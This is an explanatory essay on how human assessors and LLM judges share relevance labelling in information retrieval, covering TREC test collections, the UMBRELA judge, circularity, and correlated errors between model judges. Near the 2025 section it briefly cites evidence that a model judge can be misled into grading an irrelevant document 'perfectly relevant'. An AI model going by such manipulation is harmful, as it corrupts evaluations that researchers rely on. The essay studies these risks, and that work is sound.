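# How People and Language Models Share the Work of Judging: From Full Human Control to Model Verdicts That People Accept or Reject

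## Who does what when people and language models judge together

Researchers need labels to find out whether a search engine, chatbot or other AI system works well. A label, also called a judgment, is a recorded verdict on one item, such as whether a document is relevant to a query, whether a citation supports a claim, or which of two answers is better. For decades, people supplied almost all labels. Some were trained assessors, professionals who work under supervision. From about 2010, many were crowd workers, whom researchers hire online and pay by the task. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, now supply labels too. A researcher puts the query, the document and some instructions into a prompt, and the model returns "relevant" or "not relevant". A model used this way is called an LLM judge. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*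 (2024) reports that Microsoft's search engine Bing has used LLM labels since late 2022.

People and models can also split the work. An assessor may read a model's summary instead of the document, accept or reject labels that a model has already assigned, or see only the few cases on which the model had low confidence. Whoever publishes the result can truthfully write that humans were involved in all of these arrangements, but how much the assessor controls varies a great deal.

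### Test collections and their price

Information retrieval, the research field behind search engines, has relied on relevance labels since the 1960s. Its basic instrument is the test collection, which *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) defines as a set of documents, a set of information needs called topics, and a set of judgments on which documents a search should return for each topic. A team runs its system over the documents and uses the judgments to score the resulting ranked list (a "run"). Different teams can then compare their systems without recruiting users.

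Nobody can read half a million documents for every topic, so the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual exercise sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses pooling. The organisers merge the top-ranked documents from many participating systems, an assessor judges that pool, and all other documents count as not relevant. TREC-8, in 1999, had 50 topics and about 525,000 documents from newspapers and government sources. Forty-one groups submitted 129 runs, and NIST pooled the top 100 documents from 71 of them, which gave the assessors 86,830 documents to judge. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this took more than 700 assessor hours and cost about 15,000 US dollars, or roughly half a minute and 17 cents per document.

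Organising the work takes effort too. Soboroff (2024) reports in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that a typical TREC track occupies six contractors for two to four weeks, and someone has to train them, monitor them and write the software they use.

The labels can last, though. Voorhees and colleagues tested whether neural search systems, which did not exist in 1999, would find relevant documents that the TREC-8 pools had missed. TREC assessors judged 3,842 additional documents retrieved by the newer systems and some previously unpooled runs. Only 158 were relevant, and the ranking of all 134 runs barely changed.

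Scoring treats the labels as the truth, so Soboroff argues that it cannot show a system to be better than whoever wrote them, whether a person or a model. For example, a search engine gets no credit for finding a good document that the labeller wrongly rejected. When a model writes the labels, systems built on a similar model may also get an undeserved advantage, a problem known as circularity.

### Cohen's kappa and Kendall's tau

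Anyone who proposes to replace assessors, or to help them, first has to show that the new labels resemble the old ones. Percentage agreement is a poor guide, because most documents are irrelevant to most queries and two careless judges will agree on those anyway. Suppose an assessor and a model each mark 10 of 100 documents as relevant, and only 2 of these are the same documents. They still agree on 84 of the 100. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

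κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. In the example, pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For graded labels, such as 0 to 3, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises a gap of three grades more than a gap of one.

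Kappa compares labels one by one. Many researchers care less about single labels than about which system comes out ahead, and for that they use Kendall's tau. Take every pair of systems and check whether two sets of labels put the pair in the same order. With C pairs in the same order and D in the opposite order, and leaving ties aside:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Four systems form six pairs, so a single swapped pair lowers tau to 0.67. Voorhees and colleagues warn that tau is this coarse when few systems are compared, and that it also drops when two systems with almost equal scores trade places, which may not matter in practice. In their own test, with 134 runs, tau was above 0.99.

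A judge can have low agreement with other judges on individual labels (kappa) and still rank systems in nearly the same order (tau). Ellen Voorhees showed in 1998 that although people often disagree about relevance, swapping one set of human judges for another leaves the order of systems largely intact, because the disagreements do not favour any system. In 2001, Soboroff labelled random documents from the pool as relevant, and the best systems scored about as badly as the worst. Random labels favoured systems that retrieved the same documents as many others, while the best systems stood out by finding documents that the others did not. Whether errors favour particular systems therefore matters more than how many errors there are, so an LLM judge with a consistent bias is a bigger worry than an assessor who sometimes makes mistakes when tired.

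### The spectrum of arrangements

In 2023, Faggioli and colleagues described the possible divisions of labour as a spectrum of four levels, with eight ways to organise the task. One of their sample queries, "do lemons cure cancer?", helps show how these divisions differ. Suppose the item to judge is a web page recommending lemon juice as a cancer treatment. The page is on topic but almost certainly wrong, and they hold that an assessor should mark such a page non-relevant.

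| Level | Who does what | The lemon page |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | People judge everything without support | An assessor reads the page and marks it non-relevant |
| Human judgment | People judge, with aids such as highlighting and clustering | The software highlights "lemon" and "cancer" and groups similar pages; the assessor reads and marks |
| AI assistance | People judge with model-written summaries at hand | The assessor reads a three-line summary of the page, then marks it |
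| AI assistance | People and models each take the sub-tasks they are good at | The model extracts the medical claims; the assessor checks whether they are true and marks the page |
| Human verification | Two models each give a judgment and a person picks the better one | One model returns "relevant", the other "non-relevant"; the assessor picks the second |
| Human verification | One model gives a judgment, perhaps with an explanation, and a person accepts or rejects it | The model returns "relevant, because the page answers the question"; the assessor rejects this |
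| Human verification | Several models with different characteristics work as crowd workers under human control | Five differently prompted models vote; a person chose the panel and inspects the votes |
| Fully automated | The model's judgment stands | The model returns "relevant", and that label enters the test collection |

The model's role changes from helper to first judge between the second and third levels. Under AI assistance the assessor still produces the label, whereas under human verification the model produces it before the assessor gets involved. Faggioli and colleagues expect that at this third level people might not have to intervene in most cases. When two models are used, they suggest that a person steps in only if the models disagree. That would save a lot of time, but nobody would look at the lemon page if both models labeled it "relevant", and they note that models with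 similar training data may give highly correlated judgments.

They worry that a model's bias may carry over into the final labels even when people verify its work, since those people might not recognise every bias. They also expect that a model's labels and explanations may lead assessors to rely on it too much.

The fourth row, which they call balanced competence partitioning, is the vaguest of the eight. It assigns each task to whichever party does it better, and they admit that placing the balance point inside AI assistance is optimistic. Most of them did not consider full automation the best path to credible research. They thought AI assistance was the most credible and least explored option for using LLMs in evaluation.

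The spectrum grew out of a working group at a seminar in January 2023. *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education*, the seminar's report, edited by Bauer, Carterette and colleagues (2023), lists nine steps and gives the human and machine shares for each. Fully human work is 100% human and 0% machine, judging from summaries is 80/20, and a first pass by a model with human verification is 30/60. The "3-Brain Setup", with two machines and one person, is 32/58, and the human decision overrides the machines'. Three of the nine rows add up to only 90%, so the shares are best taken as rough positions on a line. The last step, "LLM is beyond human", covers models that judge better than people do. The group noted that if human labels are the gold standard, a model that corrects a human mistake appears to have made one itself. The seminar version has no row for models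 as crowd workers.

The names have also changed, which can confuse readers who compare versions. Bauer and colleagues use "model-in-the-loop" for the machine-heavy half of the line, where the person only verifies. *Who determines what is relevant?* (2024), the version for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, uses "model in the loop" when a person decides with a model's help and "human in the loop" when the person verifies. The level names of 2023 are less ambiguous. The 2024 version also widens "two LLMs" to "two (or more)". In the accept-or-reject row, the model used to produce a judgment, but now it "makes a decision" that a human can accept or reject. The new wording seems closer to what happens if the human rarely objects.

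### The pilot of 2023 and later figures

Faggioli and colleagues also tested fully automated judging, in January and February 2023. Their tests are now old, but they still shape the debate about LLM judges. They began with a sample of 1,000 topic–document pairs from TREC-8, half of them relevant. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 agreed with the assessors on 90% of the non-relevant documents but only 47% of the relevant ones (kappa 0.38). YouChat, the chat assistant of the search engine You.com, erred in the other direction on a sample of passages from the TREC 2021 Deep Learning track. It recognized 96 of 100 highly relevant passages but also marked 42 of 100 non-relevant ones as relevant. The researchers had not tuned either prompt.

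In the larger test, GPT-3.5 re-judged all 10,828 passages in the pool for that 2021 track's 53 questions, using a longer prompt with five labelled examples. The assessors had used four grades, which the researchers merged into two for the comparison. The model and the assessors agreed on 70% of the passages, compared with 59% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.26. In a similar experiment in 1998, Gordon Cormack, Christopher Palmer and Charles Clarke found a kappa of 0.52 between two sets of human judgments. Of the 3,427 passages that the assessors had marked relevant, GPT-3.5 marked 1,433 relevant.

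The human and model rankings of the systems agreed more closely than the labels themselves did. The same run came first under both sets of labels. But the model's labels distinguished fewer pairs of runs. Differences in mean average precision, a standard measure of ranking quality, were statistically significant for 65% of all pairs under the GPT-3.5 labels, compared with 72% under the human labels.

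The whole exercise cost 111.90 dollars, about one cent per label. Clarke, Alexandra Vtyurina and Mark Smucker had reported 25 cents per human label for a task of similar scope, with untrained judges. This 25-fold difference in cost explains why people kept pursuing the idea despite a kappa of 0.26.

Lower cost was one argument for using models to judge relevance. Models also do not get bored, their judgment of one document is not affected by the previous one, and they can read languages for which no assessor is available. Faggioli and colleagues raised the objections that relevance is ultimately for the human user to decide, and that nobody had shown the differences between model and human judgments to be unsystematic. They did not reach agreement among themselves.

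Newer models come closer to people, though *TRUE* (2025), which proposes a structured way of prompting for relevance labels, still reports kappas of only about 0.20 to 0.45 with human labels. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) tested o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on whether images and captions match. Its agreement with single annotators was 0.57 to 0.61, compared with 0.64 to 0.68 between annotators. Against the majority vote of the three annotators, o3 scored 0.65, which would have made it look equal to people. Comparing it with individuals is fairer because a majority vote reduces the effect of individual slips.

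*NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese search dataset, gives less reassuring results. Weighted kappa between a model and a person was mostly between 0.41 and 0.60, with a few pairs lower, while people agreed with each other at 0.55 to 0.73. The models agreed among themselves at 0.63 to 0.91, partly because the set included the same model under two different prompts. But the models also shared a tendency to grade too generously, so a panel of them can be unanimous and wrong. The three datasets differ in material, language and label scale, so their results can't be combined with the 0.26 from 2023 to show a trend. The strongest current models may also do better, since o3 dates from 2025 and gpt-5-mini, one of the models in *NormasTCU*, is small.

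### Five questions for any arrangement

The spectrum sorts arrangements by how much of the judging the model does, which leaves out other contributions, such as drafting the criteria. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of systems that search first and then write an answer with citations. The information needs are short paragraphs, too broad to judge in one go. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and then GPT-4.1, broke each one into simpler parts, and people reviewed the lists and edited them where necessary. Human assessors then graded passages from 0 to 4 by how many parts they covered. One part earned a 2, two or three earned a 3, and four or more earned a 4. The arrangement belongs near the human end of the spectrum because people gave the grades, even though models drafted the lists they used. The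 track also invited participants to submit their own relevance labels, and Cohen's kappa was among the measures used to compare these with human labels.

Five questions bring out such differences, including those between two arrangements in the same row of the table.

1. Who sets the criterion? Somebody has to decide that a false page about lemons is non-relevant even though it is on topic. If the rule comes from a model's draft, or if nobody wrote it down and the model fills the gap, the assessor may apply someone else's idea of relevance with great care.

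2. Who sees the item? An assessor who reads only a summary judges the summary. If the summary leaves out the sentence that tells patients to stop chemotherapy, the assessor has no way of knowing that it was there.

3. Who forms a view first? A person who sees "relevant" before reading the page may drift towards it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. A person who reads first and sees the model's label afterwards has something to compare it with.

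4. Who decides? When person and model differ, one label goes into the collection. The right to overrule the model counts for little on items that never reach the person, so the share of items a person actually judges belongs in the answer.

5. Who checks afterwards? If assessors accept 95% of a model's labels, the model may be very good or the assessors may have stopped reading. Telling the two apart takes a sample of the same items, judged by people who have not seen the model's labels.

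## The 2024 TREC relevance assessment: four arrangements compared

In 2024 the organisers of TREC's Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) track tried several of these arrangements in one official evaluation, with NIST assessors as the human judges. Nineteen teams had submitted 77 runs, each of which ranked 100 web passages for each of 301 queries, or topics. The assessors judged some topics unaided and others with a model's help, and the model also labelled every topic on its own. Shivani Upadhyay and the other organisers published the comparison that November as *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*. They concluded that the model could replace fully manual judging when the aim is to rank systems, and that adding people to the model's work brought no obvious benefit.

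### UMBRELA, the model judge

The model judge, UMBRELA, is essentially a prompt with some software around it. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, rebuilt a method that Microsoft had described for Bing without releasing the code. At TREC it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt contains a query, a passage and four grades:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query
- 1: it seems related but does not answer the query
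- 2: it has some answer, but an unclear one or one buried in other material
- 3: it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer

The prompt then tells the model to consider the intent behind the search, measure how well the passage matches that intent and how trustworthy the passage is, and return a single whole number without reasoning.

NIST's assessors had used the same four grades in TREC's Deep Learning tracks from 2019 to 2023, so GPT-4o's grades could be compared with theirs. Kappa between GPT-4o and the assessors was 0.31 to 0.37 on the four grades, and 0.42 to 0.50 when the grades were merged into two. GPT-4o matched the assessors on about 75% of the passages they had graded 0, but on only about 30% of those they had graded 2. Ranking the systems by either set of grades still gave similar results, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87 to 0.94.

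Some of the disagreements were arguably the assessors' fault. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about the colours of the Thai flag. Upadhyay and colleagues thought the model's grade of 0 was better.

### What the assessors saw

| Arrangement | Topics | What UMBRELA did first | What the assessor saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 27 | Nothing the assessor could see | Every passage in the pool, without a grade |
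| Manual with filtering | 29 | Graded the pool and removed the passages it graded 0 | The remaining passages, without a grade |
| Manual with post-editing | 30 | Graded the pool and removed the passages it graded 0 | The remaining passages, each with UMBRELA's grade, which the assessor could keep or change |
| Fully automatic | 301 | Graded the pool | Nothing |

Filtering cut the pools by roughly 40%, which is where the saving in labour comes from. Post-editing included the same filter, so the two hybrid arrangements differed only in whether the assessor saw the model's grade. (The track also tried post-editing on a separate task, judging whether citations support an answer.)

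In both hybrids, a 0 from the model was final, which could hide disagreements between the model and an assessor. In one of the fully manual topics, for example, the query asked why cancer rates are higher on the east coast, and the pool contained a passage about cancer among people of Ashkenazi Jewish, or Eastern European, heritage. The assessor graded it perfectly relevant and UMBRELA graded it 0. The organisers agreed with UMBRELA, since the query most likely meant the east coast of the United States. They were probably right, but under filtering no assessor would have seen the passage.

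### Which ranking was correlated with which

The organisers scored the runs with two measures, nDCG@20 and Recall@100. nDCG@20 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) adds up the grades of the first 20 passages in a list, giving less weight to those further down, and divides the sum by the highest total that any ordering could reach. Recall@100 is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the first 100.

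Each value in the next table compares UMBRELA's labels with human labels for the same topics. For the filtering row, for example, the organisers scored every run on the 29 filtered topics twice, once with UMBRELA's grades and once with the grades assessors gave after the filter. For the "run level" values, they averaged each run's score over the topics, ranked the runs with each set of grades, and computed Kendall's tau between the two rankings. For the "per topic" values, they computed tau for each topic and averaged the results.

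| UMBRELA compared with | nDCG@20, run level | nDCG@20, per topic | nDCG@100, run level | nDCG@100, per topic | Recall@100, run level | Recall@100, per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 0.890 | 0.553 | 0.944 | 0.767 | 0.929 | 0.829 |
| Manual with filtering | 0.885 | 0.616 | 0.922 | 0.783 | 0.931 | 0.873 |
| Manual with post-editing | 0.867 | 0.718 | 0.943 | 0.829 | 0.919 | 0.880 |

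With a tau of 0.890, the two sets of labels rank about one pair of runs in eighteen in opposite orders. On a single topic, where tau is 0.553, they do so for more than one pair in five. Averaging over topics removes much of the disagreement, so UMBRELA's labels are much more reliable for finding the best system overall than for finding the best one on a particular question.

The per-topic values for nDCG@20 rise from 0.553 to 0.616 with filtering and to 0.718 with post-editing. Part of that rise is automatic, because passages the filter removes go unjudged and so count as not relevant under both sets of labels. The increase from filtering to post-editing is more informative, because both hybrids used the filter and post-editing added only the visible grade. That increase looks like anchoring, though the topics also differed.

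A run-level tau of 0.89 is less impressive than it seems, judging by *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025), which tested the same prompt on weaker models. On the 2019 Deep Learning data, GPT-4o had a four-grade kappa of 0.361 and a tau of 0.893. LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, had a kappa of only 0.108 and a tau of 0.894. Google's FLAN-T5-large, with 783 million parameters, was close to chance on the labels (kappa 0.050) but still reached a tau of 0.862, though its tau was lower on the 2020 data, at 0.717. When the competing systems differ widely in quality, even a poor judge can put most pairs in the right order.

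### Did the assessors really add nothing?

The organisers based their claim about human involvement on a comparison that the table above does not show. They took the fully manual ranking as the gold standard. If assessors improve on the model's labels, the rankings from filtered or post-edited labels should be closer to that standard than UMBRELA's own ranking is. The organisers saw no obvious difference, and concluded that the extra human effort was not worthwhile.

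But no topic went through more than one of the human arrangements. UMBRELA's ranking and the manual ranking came from the same 27 topics, whereas the post-edited ranking came from 30 others. A system that is good on medical questions and bad on history will move up or down with the choice of topics, whoever writes the labels. The hybrid rankings could therefore differ from the manual ranking because of the topics, while UMBRELA's could not. They still looked about as close to the manual ranking as UMBRELA's did, which could even count in their favour. Settling the question would require judging the same topics under all the arrangements, or at least measuring how well two purely human rankings agree when they come from different topics.

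The samples were also small. When the organisers repeatedly drew 18 of the 27 manual topics at random, the run-level tau for nDCG@20 averaged 0.811 ± 0.06. With 9 topics it averaged 0.768. The three arrangements differ by only 0.023 on that measure, well within the variation from sampling topics. The assessors chose their own topics, so if they preferred queries they found clear or interesting, the results may not carry over to the other topics. Any difference in what they chose under each arrangement would also be hard to separate from the effect of the arrangement.

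The study therefore did not detect a benefit from human involvement, but its design could have detected only a large one. It also tested for that benefit only in the ranking of systems. Corrections to individual labels matter more for training a search engine on those labels, or for finding out why it failed on a particular query.

The visible grades may have influenced the assessors in the post-editing arrangement, but the assessors did not simply approve them. They lowered 182 passages from "perfectly relevant" to "highly relevant" and another 4 from "perfectly relevant" to "not relevant". They also raised 75 passages from "related" to "perfectly relevant".

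### Assessors were stricter than the model

When UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed, UMBRELA usually gave the higher grade. On the fully manual topics, where the assessors worked without UMBRELA's grades, UMBRELA and the assessors both gave the top grade to 263 passages. UMBRELA gave the top grade to another 384 that the assessors marked one grade lower.

The organisers attribute this partly to inferences that a person would consider unwarranted. For a query about how to dispose of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a document about recycling batteries and light bulbs, which the assessor marked not relevant. Sometimes the model's inference was good. For a query about the changes Marius made in the Roman Empire, one document gave clues that described him without naming him. UMBRELA inferred his identity and gave the document a 3, while the assessor gave it a 0.

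The study could not show how unusual these differences are. Two assessors would also disagree with each other, but the budget did not allow for a second assessor on the same topics. A different prompt might make the model stricter.

If a judge overrates every system equally, the ranking doesn't change. But the best systems fill the top of their lists with good passages, so their order may depend on the difference between a 2 and a 3, which is where UMBRELA and the assessors differed most. Tau across all 77 runs could be high even if the best systems were in the wrong order.

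### The objection from circularity

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, looked for that problem. Both had helped to write the 2023 spectrum. They credited the study for using new queries, whose labels GPT-4o could not have seen in training, and they reproduced the high overall correlation. But among the 20 systems that people ranked highest, tau fell to 0.51, and among the top 15 it was 0.56. The system that UMBRELA ranked first would have come fifth under human labels. Researchers who reuse a test collection usually want to show that they have beaten the best existing system, so they most need the top of the ranking to be accurate.

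Some of that drop is expected because the top systems have similar scores, and Clarke and Dietz note that there were only 27 manually judged topics and no error bars. Two human assessors might also disagree about the top 20. Without a second set of human labels, neither side can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the model.

Their other objection would hold even if the correlation were perfect today. Suppose someone asks how long cooked lentils keep in the fridge, and there are four passages to choose from:

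| Passage | Person's label | Model judge's label |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Cooked lentils keep for about five days in the fridge" | Relevant | Relevant |
| B: a storage chart with the row "boiled pulses, chilled: 5 days" | Relevant | Not relevant |
| C: an advertisement for lunchboxes that repeats the question as its heading | Not relevant | Relevant |
| D: a history of lentil farming | Not relevant | Not relevant |

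An ordinary search engine returns passages A and B. A second team's engine runs the model judge over all four passages and returns the two it approves, A and C. Under the person's labels, the ordinary engine gets two out of two and the second engine gets one. Under the model's labels, the scores are reversed, because the second engine's results contain the same mistakes as the labels used to score them. The error on passage C is realistic. Soboroff cites work by Marwah Alaofi and colleagues in which passages that models wrongly accepted often contained words from the query.

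Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had tried this at the 2024 track. For a run called uwc1, they pooled the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them with a prompt from the 2023 pilot, and then had a model compare the best passages in pairs. Their prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so they did not need the organisers' exact judge. The run came fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under human labels.

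Honest teams can also end up in this position, because reordering search results by a model's relevance grades is a good technique. When Clarke and Dietz reordered all the submitted runs by UMBRELA's grades, scores under the human labels improved consistently, so teams have good reason to build something like the judge into their systems. But once all the systems contained UMBRELA, tau between its ranking and the human one fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five, where seven of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on nDCG under UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 under human labels.

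This simulation is a worst case because it used the same labels to reorder the runs and to score them. The reordering also made the systems more alike, and tau is unstable when systems are nearly equal. The inflated scores are harder to dismiss, because a benchmark that gives 0.95 to a system that people would score at 0.70 has almost no room left to measure improvement.

Soboroff had reached a similar conclusion by argument two months before the study appeared. He also co-wrote the study, so its own team disagreed. In his view retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, because search engines and judges both predict which documents are relevant. Anyone who had the labels could get a perfect score by submitting a run that lists the relevant documents first. Participants don't have the assessors' labels in advance, but if a public model writes the labels, every participant can produce something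 close to them. He also asks why, if the model judges relevance so well, it shouldn't be used as the search engine.

An evaluation cannot show that a system is better than whoever wrote the labels, so a model's labels also go out of date once a better model appears. Soboroff concedes that human labels have the same limit. He accepts it because human performance is the traditional goal for search engines, while each new model is supposed to outperform the last.

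His argument allows for a model judge that has more information than the systems it measures, for instance one fine-tuned on human labels for the same topics. He also suggests that a model could monitor the assessor's judgments for mistakes, but he warns against prompting the assessor with "Did you mean 'relevant'?" because people tend to trust the computer more than they should.

### What changed in 2025

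The organisers kept human assessors for the 2025 track, although their own study had suggested that they could drop them. Upadhyay and colleagues report that NIST's assessors judged passages for 22 of the 105 queries, again choosing the queries themselves. They had time for only the three highest-priority submissions from each group. The organisers also ran automatic labelling, but replaced the single GPT-4o judge with a panel that included GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. An entry in NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025) describes one version of the panel as a majority vote over variants of UMBRELA.

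Upadhyay and colleagues call the automatic labels a "reliable run-level surrogate" for human ones, with more disagreement on individual queries. They published both sets of scores for 46 retrieval runs, so anyone can repeat the test that the 2024 labels did badly on. Comparing the runs pair by pair on nDCG@30 gives a tau of about 0.92 over all the runs, 0.81 among the 20 that people ranked highest, 0.71 among the top 15 and 0.51 among the top 10. The same run came first under both sets of labels. Agreement near the top was clearly better than in 2024, when tau was 0.51 for the top 20 and 0.56 for the top 15. Many of the remaining swaps were between runs with nearly equal scores, such as those that people ranked sixth to ninth, which were within 0.003 of each other.

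The closer agreement in 2025 should not be credited to newer models alone. That year's queries were several sentences long, there were fewer runs, and the measure covered ten more passages per query. The organisers also gave the models the same breakdown of each query into parts that the assessors had, which may have increased agreement whichever model was used.

The judges and the systems also overlapped, since a Qwen3 re-ranker produced the track's baseline run and a Qwen3 model was on the panel. That run came seventh under both human and automatic labels, so it gained no places from the overlap. This is mildly reassuring, but it is one run, and the other models on the panel could have outvoted Qwen3. The result also doesn't show what would happen if many teams built their systems around the panel. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) still describes heavy reliance on automated assessment as risky,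 citing evidence that a model can be misled into grading an irrelevant document "perfectly relevant".

Agreement on individual labels remained low. Five groups submitted 36 sets of relevance labels to the 2025 track, and the best had agreement fractions of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the assessors on a five-grade scale.

The human labels also helped with scoring written answers, which the 2024 comparison had not covered. The organisers scored answers using "nuggets", the pieces of information that a good answer should contain, extracted from passages labelled at least "related". Fully automatic scores, for which models also chose the passages, agreed least with fully manual scores on how many essential nuggets an answer fully covered. Agreement improved when the organisers used human relevance labels to choose the passages and left the rest to the models.

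## Choosing between two models' judgments

In the spectrum's two-model arrangement, a person chooses between two models' judgments. Faggioli and colleagues took the idea from preference testing, where people compare two results instead of grading each one. At TREC in 2024, by contrast, the assessors who saw a model's grade saw only UMBRELA's.

The person can choose every time or only when the models disagree. With yes/no labels, two models that both return "relevant" leave nothing to choose between, so a person who checks every page has to read it and be free to reject both labels. This amounts to ordinary human judging with two suggestions, which is safer but saves little time. If the person steps in only when the models disagree, accuracy depends on how often both models are wrong together.

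### Fewer disagreements, more hidden errors

Suppose two models each label the same 1,000 web pages as relevant or not relevant, and each is wrong on 200 of them. A person judges every page on which the models disagree and always gets it right. The only wrong labels left are on pages where both models are wrong, because with two possible labels, both models must have chosen the same wrong one.

If the models' errors are independent, the second model is also wrong on a fifth of the 200 pages that the first got wrong, or 40 pages. Each model is wrong alone on 160 pages, so the person judges 320 pages, and 40 wrong labels (4% of the total) go into the collection without anyone checking them.

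If the errors are correlated, more wrong labels get through. The phi coefficient (φ) measures the correlation. It is 0 if one model's errors are unrelated to the other's, and 1 if both models are wrong on exactly the same items. For two models with the same error rate p:

share of items on which both are wrong = p² + φp(1 − p)

share of items on which they disagree = 2p(1 − p)(1 − φ)

With p at 20%, the 1,000 pages divide up like this:

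| Error correlation (φ) | Both models right | Models disagree, person judges | Both models wrong, nobody looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 320 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 672 | 256 | 72 |
| 0.4 | 704 | 192 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 720 | 160 | 120 |
| 1 | 800 | 0 | 200 |

When the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the person does half as much work as when the errors are independent, but three times as many wrong labels get through. Both changes happen because the models agree when they make a mistake together, so the person never sees the page.

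A team using this arrangement sees only how often the models disagree, and can easily mistake a low rate for a sign that the labels are accurate. Two models with independent errors on about 9% of pages would also disagree on 16% of them, but they would leave fewer than 1% of the labels wrong instead of 12%. The team can tell these cases apart only by having people judge a sample of the agreed pages. About 1 in 100 agreed labels is wrong if the errors are independent, compared with about 14 in 100 in the other case, so even a small sample would usually be enough.

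The example also assumes that the person is always right. Pages on which two models disagree are probably harder to judge than average, and an assessor who got one in ten of them wrong would add another 16 wrong labels if the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, or 32 if the errors were independent.

### How correlated real models are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ for every pair of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label of 100 annotators was treated as correct. φ averaged 0.39 across the pairs. It was 0.35 and 0.33 on two similar datasets, and 0.44 on RewardBench, where the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, but asking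 the models to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46.

Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either. Pairs from the same developer had a φ of about 0.44, only slightly above the average for mixed pairs, and the most correlated pair of all was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Each was wrong on about 32% of the items. At that correlation, both were wrong on about 23% of the items, compared with the 10% that independent errors would produce. (With three possible labels, some of those joint errors would have been different wrong answers, and a person would have seen them.)

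Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. When all nine models gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that nine equally accurate, independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

*SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling for online shopping, reports an average error correlation of 0.36 across 21 judge configurations. The developer mattered more here, as the correlation was 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports lower averages for open-weight models, from 0.13 to 0.28 depending on which judges are in the group, though changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In the worked example, averages from 0.13 to 0.44 would leave between 6% and 11% of the labels wrong. The correlation of 0.5 is therefore somewhat pessimistic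 for a typical pair, but not for the worst pairs.

None of these studies used relevance labels. But the models in *NormasTCU* shared a tendency to grade too generously, which at least suggests that the problem exists with relevance labels too.

Relevance grades often have more than two values, so two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how often that happens on multiple-choice questions, using existing answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where it would give 13%. A scale with more than two grades would therefore send some of the joint errors to the person, but fewer than if the models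 chose wrong grades at random.

Kim and colleagues also found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when the models came from different companies. If φ behaves similarly, hidden errors will fall more slowly as models improve than the models' individual scores suggest. For example, if each model's error rate halved from 20% to 10% while φ rose from 0.3 to 0.6, hidden errors would fall only from 8.8% to 6.4%.

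### Two studies with human adjudicators

Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Peerify*, used the disagreement-only version to build a dataset of 800 claims that reviewers had made about papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences. A claim might be that a paper lacks a certain experiment. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each labelled every claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. When the labels differed, a person saw the claim, the evidence and both labels, which were shown in random order and without the models' names. The person could pick one of the labels or supply another.

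The first round used the discussion between authors and reviewers as evidence, and the second used the paper itself. The models disagreed on 40% of the claims in the first round and 43% in the second, so the person still had to judge many of the claims. The person sided with GPT-5-mini in about 49% of the disagreements and with Claude in 40 to 43%, so neither model could simply have replaced the other. The person rejected both labels in 8% of the disagreements in the first round and 10% in the second.

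As a check, two annotators labelled 300 of the claims themselves. The final labels from the discussion round matched theirs on 271, or 90.3%. But that figure combines labels a person chose with labels nobody reviewed because the models agreed. If the models agreed on 60% of these 300 claims, as they did overall, the share of unreviewed labels that were wrong could be anywhere from 0%, if all 29 mismatches were on claims where the models disagreed, to 16%, if all were on claims where they agreed. The design is sensible, but the overall match rate is weak evidence about its main risk, which is that both models give the same wrong label and nobody checks it.

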